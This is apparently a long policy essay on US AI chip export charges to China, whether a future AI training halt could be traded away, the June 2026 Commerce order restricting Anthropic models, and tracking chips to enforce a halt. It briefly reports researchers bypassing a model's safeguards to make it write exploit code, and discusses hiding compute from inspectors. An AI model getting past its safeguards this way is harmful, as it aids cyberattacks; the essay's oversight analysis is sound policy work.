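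Section 232 has difficulties of its own, but the government is on firmer ground with it than it was with the emergency-powers law. Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging fees. In February 2026, when the Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under the emergency-powers law in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorise duties.

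The chip tariff does not fit the threat it is supposed to address. The proclamation says the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, then exempts nearly every chip that Americans would use. The tariff falls on chips that enter the country only because BIS requires it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law allows imposing tariffs to adjust imports. Supporters can reply that the tariff encourages companies to make chips for export in America, and that courts have usually deferred to presidents on trade. Courts may defer less since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

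If neither statute permits the charge, it conflicts with Congress's exclusive power to tax. Dong relies on an older Supreme Court case about cable television, which distinguished fees that cover the cost of a service from charges that raise general revenue. Trump did not claim to be recovering the cost of processing licences. The *Learning Resources* judgment also supports her argument, since the Court called the power to impose tariffs "very clearly a branch of the taxing power". A group of states quoted those words in their *Complaint* (2026) against another set of tariffs.

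The remaining objection is constitutional, so Congress could not fix it by passing a law. The Export Clause bars the federal government from taxing goods that leave any state for a foreign country. The Supreme Court has extended the ban to taxes on things closely tied to exporting, including the shipping documents and insurance for export cargoes. A general tax that also falls on exporters is allowed, and so is a user fee that matches the cost of a government service. A charge set as a percentage of the chips' value does not look like a user fee.

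Although the government could say that it collects the money when the chips enter the country, Dong argues that the tax is in substance on exports, because the chips enter only to be exported.

The two deals have opposite legal weaknesses. The 15 percent charge on the H20 was not supported by a statute, but those chips were to travel from Taiwan to China, and the Export Clause may not protect goods that never enter the United States. The 25 percent charge is supported by a statute, but to use it the government had to bring the H200s into the United States, where the Export Clause applies most clearly.

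### Why nobody has stopped it in court

Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, citing the fee ban. They asked for access to company records and did not ask the court to strike down the arrangement. No one appears to have challenged the charge directly since then.

Businesses have been quick to challenge other tariffs. When Trump announced new tariffs on 60 trading partners in July 2026, small businesses filed two lawsuits within days, Fortune (2026) reported. One plaintiff was Learning Resources, the toy company that had won in the Supreme Court five months earlier. An importer that defeats an ordinary tariff saves the money and keeps its goods, but if Nvidia defeated the chip tariff, it could lose its licences, since the government could refuse to let the chips be exported. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, did not expect Nvidia or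 AMD to sue over a deal they had agreed to, though he thought other exporters eventually would if such fees became routine.

ECRA makes a challenge harder still by exempting BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to contest federal agencies' decisions. Dong believes that judges could still hear a claim that BIS had broken a clear and specific prohibition, and that section 4815(c) is one. The plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS could not point to any such prohibition.

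Dong lists many possible plaintiffs besides the chipmakers, including rival chip companies selling in China, cloud providers that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI companies whose Chinese competitors get better chips, and American buyers who face longer waits. All of them would have to show that the charge harmed them and that a court could undo the harm. Dong argues that Trump would not have granted the licences without the charge, so a ruling against it would end the licences too.

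The weakness in most of these plaintiffs' cases is that a court might abolish the charge but leave the licences in place. China would then get the same chips at a lower price, and those plaintiffs would be worse off. States that tax Nvidia's profits have a more straightforward claim, because the charge reduces the profits they can tax. Chinese customers who bear part of the cost have a similar claim, but Dong doubts that they would want to risk their supply by suing. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain who could sue.

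If a government sold exemptions from a halt on AI, the developer that bought one would have good reason to defend the sale, and the people exposed to the danger might struggle to get a hearing. A legal ban on such fees is of little use if nobody can enforce it.

### How many chips reached China

The US government had found a way to charge for the H200, but the Chinese government was reluctant to let its companies buy it. In January 2026 Chinese customs stopped clearing the chips, and officials reportedly told companies not to buy them unless necessary. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

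On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that "very few" H200s had shipped and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers. In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries under its own case-by-case import licences. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

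Sales then rose quickly. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H200. But on 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, said the company was "no longer shipping" them. She gave no reason and did not say whether shipments would resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

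By late 2026, then, the Chinese government was restricting H200 sales more tightly than the American government was.

### What the money came to

The table applies each rate to the full sale price, so it shows the most the government could have earned from the sales Nvidia has reported.

| Licensed sales to China | Revenue | Rate | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, August 2025 to January 2026 | About $60 million | 15% | About $9 million, if Nvidia paid |
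| H200, quarter to July 2026 | Under $890 million | 25% | Under $225 million |
| Hopper products, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25% | $600 million |

The July figure comes from Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), in which Kress said that H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of $89 billion in data centre revenue and lowered the company's profit margins.

The true receipts could be lower, because a tariff applies to the value declared at the border, which may be less than the Chinese customer pays. If Nvidia declared only what the chips cost to make, perhaps a quarter of the sale price at its average margin, the duty on the October quarter's sales would be nearer $150 million.

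They could also be much higher. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion, several times the total sales Nvidia has reported under the H200 licences. Either the Reuters figure is too high or Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold. If all the chips came through the United States, duty was due when they arrived there, whether or not Beijing ever let them in, and it could have reached $4.5 billion.

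Even that would be a small sum for the federal government, which spends about $7 trillion a year, or $800 million an hour. At that rate, $600 million covers about 45 minutes of spending and $4.5 billion covers less than six hours. The business was also minor for Nvidia, which reported revenue of $115.8 billion in the October quarter. The licensed sales to China were about 2 percent of that.

### Did the money drive the policy?

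Officials in 2025 could not have known how little China would buy. Huang had estimated the Chinese market for more competitive data centre chips at about $50 billion a year. A quarter of that would be $12.5 billion, a large sum but less than 0.2 percent of federal spending. That revenue alone seems very unlikely to have led a government to reverse a central part of its China policy.

The order of events also suggests that revenue did not drive the decision to license the chips. The administration announced in July 2025 that it would license the H20, and Trump asked for a share of the revenue only in August. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the 15 percent looked like an add-on to the trade truce. The H200 decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang. Nvidia stood to gain far more from the sales than the Treasury did.

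Trump's account is different. He says the payment was a condition of the H20 licences, which he issued only after Huang had agreed to it. This may be partly a boast, but the payment clearly let him present a concession to China and Nvidia as a win for the public. When he announced the H200 policy, he said it would "benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Most likely, trade diplomacy and lobbying drove the decision and the payment made it easier to defend.

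That is only mildly reassuring. The sums so far have been too small to test Harrell's worry that agencies would start to issue harmful licences "because they want the cash". Permission to continue a frontier training run could be worth much more to an AI company than the H200 has been to Nvidia, and a government could charge correspondingly more for it.

### The case for selling, and the case against a price

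The administration argued that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Developers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another takes time and money. When Chinese companies use Nvidia chips, Huawei also loses customers and revenue that it needs to improve. Bessent said he did not want Huawei to build a "digital Belt and Road", meaning a network of Chinese technology across emerging markets. Kessler made a milder case for the H200, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

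Beijing's behaviour gives some support to the argument that selling chips to China prolongs its dependence. China's government has blocked imports of chips that its own companies badly want, apparently because it shares that view. But China can also defeat the strategy by blocking those imports. The argument for selling also relied on the chips being weak. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Five months after Lutnick's remark, Trump approved the H200, which the Congressional Research Service describes as the company's second-best.

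None of this explains the 25 percent charge on the sales. If selling chips to China makes America safer, it is strange to tax the sales, because the tax makes American chips more expensive and Huawei's more attractive.

Critics from both parties objected more to the government taking a share of the revenue than to the sale itself. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said the H20 deal signalled to the world that "American national security principles are negotiable for the right fee". He argued that if the chips were dangerous, the government should ban them rather than profit from them. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, warned against a precedent that gives the government an incentive to grant licences. Wendy Cutler, a former trade negotiator, wrote that licences now appeared to be for sale.

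Krishnamoorthi's dilemma leaves out chips that are only somewhat dangerous, where a government might reasonably accept a small risk in return for a large benefit. A tax could also reduce the risk by discouraging some purchases. But BIS could already limit purchases more directly with its volume cap, and the government has not tied the revenue to any defence against the chips it allows to be exported.

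Charging for licences also damaged the government's credibility. For three years the United States had told its allies and its own companies that these controls existed for military reasons and were not negotiable. Jennifer Lind, an international relations specialist at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that decisions now seemed to rest on "political whim" rather than careful estimates of Chinese military power, which she called "ruinous" for export controls. Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, was more hopeful in August 2025. He expected the backlash from Congress, the press and officials to discourage any further weakening. Four months later Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. He kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips off the market there, although he had talked in August about selling a reduced version of those as well.

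## Judge whether a halt power would be traded in a crisis

Of the four American controls that came up in talks with China, the US government lifted or suspended three within three months. A halt on AI that one official could lift as easily would probably not last much longer once someone with enough leverage wanted it gone. Judging by the chip controls, a government could give a halt away in five ways:

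1. Suspension by order. An official pauses the halt by notice or letter, with no vote or hearing, as BIS did when it prolonged the pause on the Affiliates Rule in November 2026 without giving a reason.
2. Sale of exemptions. The halt stays in force but a company pays to escape it, as Nvidia does through the 25 percent charge on H200s bound for China.
3. Slack enforcement. Officials leave the rules alone and stop acting on violations, as the Commerce Department reportedly did over smuggled Nvidia chips.
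4. Exchange for a rival's concession. A government gives up the halt to get something unrelated from another state, as Washington did when it dropped the software licences for faster rare-earth shipments.
5. Diversion to another purpose. Officials use the power for something other than the danger it was meant for, such as disciplining a company, which critics suspect the Commerce Department of doing to Anthropic in June 2026.

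One episode can involve several of these. At Busan, Trump traded the Affiliates Rule for mineral shipments, and BIS carried out the American side of the deal by order.

Slack enforcement is the hardest to prove because nobody has to sign anything. One sign of it is a gap in additions to the Entity List. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024 but none between October 2025 and late June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. When Reuters asked why, BIS said only that it uses "many policy and enforcement tools" (Reuters, via Malay Mail, 2026). The gap began in the month of the Busan deal, which is circumstantial evidence that officials were trying not to upset the truce.

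The smuggling investigation into Megaspeed may provide better evidence. After 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Jensen Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known (Gioino 2026, *Troubling and potentially telling*). On 3 December Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why "our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scissors and Wong (2026, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*) accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". A Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department's letters, which would show what officials had told Nvidia. If the letters contain clear warnings, the department will have to explain why it did so little else.

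### When an officeholder would trade

A simple rule covers most of these cases. An officeholder trades when

price offered > value of keeping the halt + legal cost + political cost + time cost.

All five amounts are as the officeholder sees them. The price includes relief from a threat, so a rival can offer to end an embargo it imposed. The value of keeping the halt may be far below its value to the world, because a president with two years left in office may care little about a danger ten years away. The legal cost covers the risk of losing in court and the effort of getting any consent the law requires. The political cost is the anger of voters, legislators and allies. The time cost is the damage the country suffers during the procedure for suspending the halt.

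For the Affiliates Rule, the legal and time costs were close to zero, since BIS needed only a short notice.

The numbers in this example are invented. A rival cuts off a mineral and promises to restore supplies if the government suspends its halt. Factories have 60 days of stocks, and once these run out the country loses $2 billion a day. The officeholder expects the embargo to last 150 days if nobody gives in. That would mean 90 days of shortage, so the rival's offer is worth $180 billion in avoided losses.

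| Invented figures | One person can suspend the halt | Suspension needs 90 days of review |
|---|---|---|
| Value placed on keeping the halt | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Legal and political cost | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Time cost | None | $60 billion (30 days without stocks) |
| Total | $120 billion | $190 billion |
| Decision at a price of $180 billion | Trade | Keep the halt |

The review only narrowly changes the decision. An officeholder who can act alone gives in if the embargo seems likely to last more than 120 days. The 90-day review raises that threshold by 35 days, to 155. Doubling the stocks to 120 days would raise it by 60 days, even without a review, because it reduces the value of what the rival can offer.

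The review has a larger effect on the rival. Suppose the embargo costs the rival $1 billion a day in lost sales, and the rival values ending the halt at $75 billion. If one person can suspend the halt, the rival can expect an answer by the time stocks run out on day 60, after losing at most $60 billion, so the embargo is worth trying. If suspending the halt requires a 90-day review, the rival loses at least $90 billion, so the embargo isn't worth trying even if it is certain to succeed.

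This works only if the rival believes that nobody can skip the review. If it wrongly thinks someone can, it will start the embargo anyway, and the country will go 30 days without the mineral before it can lawfully give in. A review that takes longer than the stocks last also encourages officials to start one on the first day of any embargo. After a few such episodes, the review might become routine.

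Trump and Xi made their deal in Busan three weeks after China announced its rare-earth controls. If the law had required a 90-day review before any export control was suspended, Trump could have offered only to start the review, which would have ended in late January 2026.

### Why sincere officials give in

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building a dam to letting them flood, so they build anyway and the government pays for the dam. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best plan to follow when the time comes.

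A government that adopts a halt wants everyone to believe it will last, and its officials may be entirely sincere at the time. But once an embargo cuts off minerals, suspending the halt may look less damaging than keeping it. A rival who foresees this has a reason to start the embargo, and a company might build a data centre too large for any permitted use, expecting officials to grant an exemption rather than let it stand idle.

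Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress could make new economic rules take effect only after two years. The emergency exception suits a halt power poorly, because an emergency is when someone is most likely to want to trade that power away.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house that the seller values at $15,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The forfeit discourages concessions, as the legal and political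 costs in the decision rule do. It shares a weakness with the 90-day review, because a seller who has not heard of the bet, or doubts that anyone will enforce it, will keep demanding more.

A promise is credible when others can see that it would be hard to break, and that often requires giving someone else a veto. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, makes this argument about England. Before the revolution of 1688, kings could borrow money and then change the terms, so lenders were wary. Afterwards the king needed Parliament's consent for taxes and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the borrowing paid for a war with France. Historians dispute how much of this rise the constitutional changes explain, but the mechanism is plausible. A president who cannot lift a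 halt alone might likewise find it easier to persuade another country to stop its own training runs.

Vetoes can be traded, as the political scientist Robert Putnam showed in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Leaders in international talks play a "two-level game", bargaining with foreigners abroad and with legislators, companies and voters at home, and a deal has to satisfy both groups. The fewer deals a leader could get approved at home, the harder that leader can press abroad, because "my legislature would never accept it" becomes true. If too few deals are acceptable, the talks fail. Leaders can also use a foreign demand as cover for something they wanted anyway. A president under pressure from AI companies to end a halt might be glad to say that Beijing had insisted on it.

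### How a halt differs from an export control

Export controls deny chips to a rival and reduce American companies' foreign sales, whereas a halt would stop American companies from developing their main product. Nvidia lobbied for months over a market that supplied about 2 percent of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Companies whose whole business was at stake would presumably lobby harder and pay more.

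An exemption from a halt would also be worth more than an export licence, because the exempt company could train a larger model while the law barred its competitors from doing so. It would then have the only better model on the market, and a stricter halt would make the exemption worth even more. An export licence gives less of an advantage. If Nvidia gets one for China, AMD can apply for one too, and both can keep selling elsewhere.

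A mutual halt could face less foreign pressure than chip controls do. China wants the United States to drop its chip controls. If China had joined a mutual halt because it also feared superintelligence, it would want the American half to stay in force and would have little reason to withhold rare earths to get American companies training again. Countries outside the agreement could still use this kind of pressure, and a partner might demand an exemption for its own project.

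Both governments in a mutual halt may decide to abandon it together, whereas with chip controls at least one side wants the control kept. They might do so because companies in both countries are pressing for relief, or because each government suspects the other of preparing to leave. If both agree to raise the ceiling on training runs "temporarily", no government with a stake in the agreement is left to object. How likely this is depends on what each side wants most. If each prefers a mutual halt to racing ahead alone, trust and good inspection may be enough to preserve it. If each would rather race ahead while the other waits, both also need to fear the consequences of being caught.

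Suspending a halt is also harder to undo than suspending an export control. BIS can restore the Affiliates Rule, but restoring a halt would not reverse any training done during the suspension, and anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can copy them. Ten thousand H100s at half their rated speed could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in about nine days. A hundred thousand could finish a run 25 times as large in a little over three weeks. BIS prolonged its pause on the Affiliates Rule by two months, which would be ample time to defeat the purpose of a halt.

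| Way of trading | In a mutual halt, compared with chip controls | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension by order | Less tempting, more damaging | It frees the partner too, and a short pause is enough for a large run |
| Sale of exemptions | Stronger | Domestic companies have far more at stake |
| Slack enforcement | Depends on inspection | A partner's inspectors may notice, but governments may hide their own projects |
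| Exchange for a rival's concession | Weaker, except as mutual defection | The partner may want the halt kept |
| Diversion to another purpose | Stronger | The power covers every large AI developer at home |

If only one country halts, most of these advantages disappear. Its rivals would welcome the halt and so would not demand that it end, but its own companies would have a strong argument for exemptions.

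### The nearest real case: June 2026

The US government has already made a company withdraw AI models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

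Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Such a letter takes effect at once and requires no rulemaking (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). BIS had often used these letters to block chip sales to China but had never applied one to an AI model. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that their review was not required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

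The legal argument for the letter was weak in places. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that answering a foreigner's question over the internet counts as exporting the model, because the user never receives its weights or code. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The House had voted in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests members did not think the law already applied. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

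The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. David Sacks said this made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding, but the finding is specific enough for others to check.

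Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and promised the government early access to new models and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

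This looks mostly like a settlement about the danger itself rather than a trade. The filter, the testing and the reporting all addressed misuse of the models, whereas soybeans had nothing to do with chips. The promise of compute is closer to a trade, although Anthropic offered it for safety work. No rule set how much a company had to offer, so the next one in the same position could not know what would be enough.

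*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay published by Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was also difficult to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. A halt that covered every developer would avoid the first problem but make the second much worse.

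The more serious worry is that officials would use a halt power for other ends, such as punishing a company. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says it is hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company motivated it. Kessler said BIS had acted on its own evaluation of the risk. The conditions for lifting the controls partly support his account, because they were about security and the government accepted them within three weeks. But without a published standard, an outsider cannot rule out either motive.

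Later events made the power look more like a general means of control. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary framework for new models. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model.

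Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published its framework when Conner asked, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which models it covered and who had seen it. In an earlier article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner imagines officials giving one political party's committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party's. Nobody has reported this happening, but a secret framework might make it difficult to detect. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

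Anthropic took a similar position on the day of the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process, and that the order did not follow such a process.

The episode is a limited test of a halt because the order restricted who could use two finished models and, as far as is known, did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. It also involved only one company, which chose to comply within hours. Still, it shows that the United States can very quickly make a leading developer restrict the use of its models, and that a single department can decide when the restriction ends.

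### Three other crises

A military confrontation might put the most pressure on a halt. Suppose American and Chinese ships face each other near Taiwan while both countries observe a mutual halt, and commanders ask for a better model to find weaknesses in enemy networks. In June 2026, Anthropic already described Mythos 5 as better at this than all but the most skilled human experts. The likely first step is a secret exemption for the armed forces, which officials could defend on the same national security grounds as the halt. Inspectors would probably go home, and each side would then have to guess what the other was training.

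Officials might also want to use the halt mechanism as a weapon by switching off the other side's chips. A partner that thinks this is possible has a reason to remove the disabling functions in peacetime. Under the decision rule, war makes trading the halt away look necessary for national survival, and it makes keeping the halt less valuable because nobody can check that the enemy is keeping it too. A 90-day review is unlikely to restrain a president who thinks an attack is days away. Designers can more realistically hope to prevent the halt itself from starting a crisis, and to make the halt easy to restore after one.

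In a market crash, an officeholder might trade the halt for calmer markets, even without an offer from a foreign rival or a promise from anyone. Share prices would fall, perhaps because of the halt, and pension funds, banks and AI companies would all ask for relief. Independent bodies can also give way to this kind of pressure. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress told the private board that sets American accounting standards that if it did not relax its rules on valuing banks' assets, Congress would. The board relaxed them three weeks later.

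The board may have had good reasons, since some of those assets had no working market. But an independent keyholder who expects to be overruled may prefer to make a small concession first. In a crash, these concessions would probably be slack enforcement and exemptions for companies in financial trouble. A government short of revenue would be tempted to sell exemptions, although the buyers would be short of money too.

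Suspected cheating is a harder case because suspending the halt might be the right response. A mutual halt may depend on each side's threat to resume if the other breaks it, so a government that could never suspend the halt would lose its main means of enforcing it. But evidence of cheating will often be ambiguous, and people who already want to resume will be inclined to believe it.

An alarm can be misleading. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that the partner is cheating in 10 of 100 similar situations. Satellite images and power data raise an alarm in 8 of those 10, but also in 9 of the 90 cases in which the partner is innocent, so 9 of the 17 alarms are false. A government that suspended the halt at every alarm would, more often than not, be punishing a partner that had kept its word, and the partner would then resume the halted work as well.

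Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up with a paused United States in about six months, which suggests that the United States could spend a few weeks checking for cheating without losing its lead. Waiting is still risky, because a hidden group of 10,000 chips could finish an R1-sized run in that time. A partner caught cheating could also offer trade concessions to keep the matter quiet, and an officeholder who wanted a successful summit might accept. Enforcement would then be slack because it had been traded for a rival's concession, and the public might never hear of it.

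### Should a halt power stay tradable?

There is a good argument against making all of this too rigid. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a halt agreed today could leave it permanently behind. Chinese leaders would want something in return for accepting that, and access to American chips is an obvious offer. A president who could not relax any chip control would have much less to offer. Putnam's point about failed talks suggests that the two countries may never agree to a halt if US law rules out every concession China might want.

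Chip access may be worth less to Beijing than American officials have assumed, given how long Beijing kept H200s out. But Beijing objected strongly when Washington restricted rented chips abroad, and several of China's largest companies want the hardware. Chips could plausibly help secure a deal but not be enough on their own.

The argument supports trading chip access for a halt, but not later trading the halt for something else. A government could offer to sell a partner more chips, under inspection, in return for a shared ceiling on training runs. The partner's concession would reduce the danger the controls were meant to address. Relaxing the ceiling in return for minerals, farm purchases or revenue would increase that danger in exchange for something unrelated. A loosely written law might let the same official make both kinds of trade, so the law would have to specify which is allowed.

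China would also need some assurance that the supply of chips would continue. After the Affiliates Rule and the remote-access rule, its negotiators have reason to doubt that the United States would keep a promise about chips through the next dispute. A president who can withdraw access over tariffs has less to offer than one whose promise is binding. Limiting the president's discretion could therefore make a bargain over the halt easier to reach.

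Whoever holds the halt power should also be able to loosen or tighten a halt for reasons connected with its purpose. For example, researchers might find a reliable way to make advanced AI safe, or discover that the ceiling was far too high. The harder task is to stop a president from using such evidence as a pretext for loosening the halt in exchange for a shipment of rare earths.

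## Track chips and check their use without creating a new bargaining tool

Jensen Huang told Congress that Nvidia had not known its chips were ending up in China. His claim is hard to disprove because nobody appears to keep a full list of where exported AI chips go. The lack of a list also suits officials who would rather not act, because they never receive evidence that they would otherwise have to ignore.

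A halt would need far better records of where each chip is, who holds it and what it is computing. But a government with such records on other countries' chips can also use them in the next trade dispute.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

To locate a chip, a trusted server times its signed reply to a random number, which is new each time so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signal covers the distance twice and cannot travel faster than light, so

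distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away (300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2). Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which lowers the likely limit to about 1,000 km. Winding cables and network equipment reduce it further. A cautious verifier would still use 1,500 km, because the signal might travel over a microwave link, which is faster than fibre.

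Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore puts the chip within 1,500 km, which rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, both more than 1,900 km away. A 15-millisecond reply allows for 2,250 km, so it can't rule out either, even if the chip is across the street on a slow connection. In Hanoi, roughly 130 km from the Chinese border, a chip would have to reply to a local server in under a millisecond to show that it isn't in China.

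Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. If two servers 2,000 km apart both get replies within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be in the overlap of two circles, an area about 1,000 km wide and 2,200 km long. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country the chip is in, but not the building.

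A chip's failure to respond to a location check is weak evidence of smuggling, since the chip may just be awaiting repair. A response shows that the chip's key is nearby, but not who is using the chip. This is a serious gap because the Institute for Progress expects China to get several times as much compute from chips rented abroad as from smuggled ones. Even location checks that caught every smuggled chip would not detect China's use of rented ones.

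### Registering new chips and finding old ones

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, compare eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. They divide enforcement into three tasks: bringing new chips into monitored facilities, finding chips that are already hidden, and keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

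New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. A register could assign each chip an ID at the factory and record each time someone tests, packages, ships, installs, repairs or scraps it. If a chip left one company and never reached the next, someone would have to explain why.

But millions of chips are already in use. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. It has confirmed which buildings house the chips for only about 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many more, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

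Searching for buildings only finds sites above a certain size. The table lists the physical signs described by Koopmanschap and Barten and how long each site would need for a forbidden training run if its chips ran at half their rated speed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations, while two of the other proposals allow up to 10²⁷.

| H100s at one site | Power | What an observer sees | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
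|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 8 months | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large water-cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 2.3 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that is difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 8 months |

Satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is trying to hide them. The evidence for that figure is thin, because it comes from one open-source satellite image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load.

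A low ceiling is thus much harder to police than a high one. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need only about two days to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ but six years to exceed 10²⁷, which would give investigators and whistleblowers plenty of time. Scher and colleagues may be right to prefer the lower limit, but no one could enforce it by satellite.

Inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on the register, which would need to start well before any halt. If every new chip goes on the register, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Every unregistered chip sold before then makes that search harder.

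### Inspecting sites and accounting for computation

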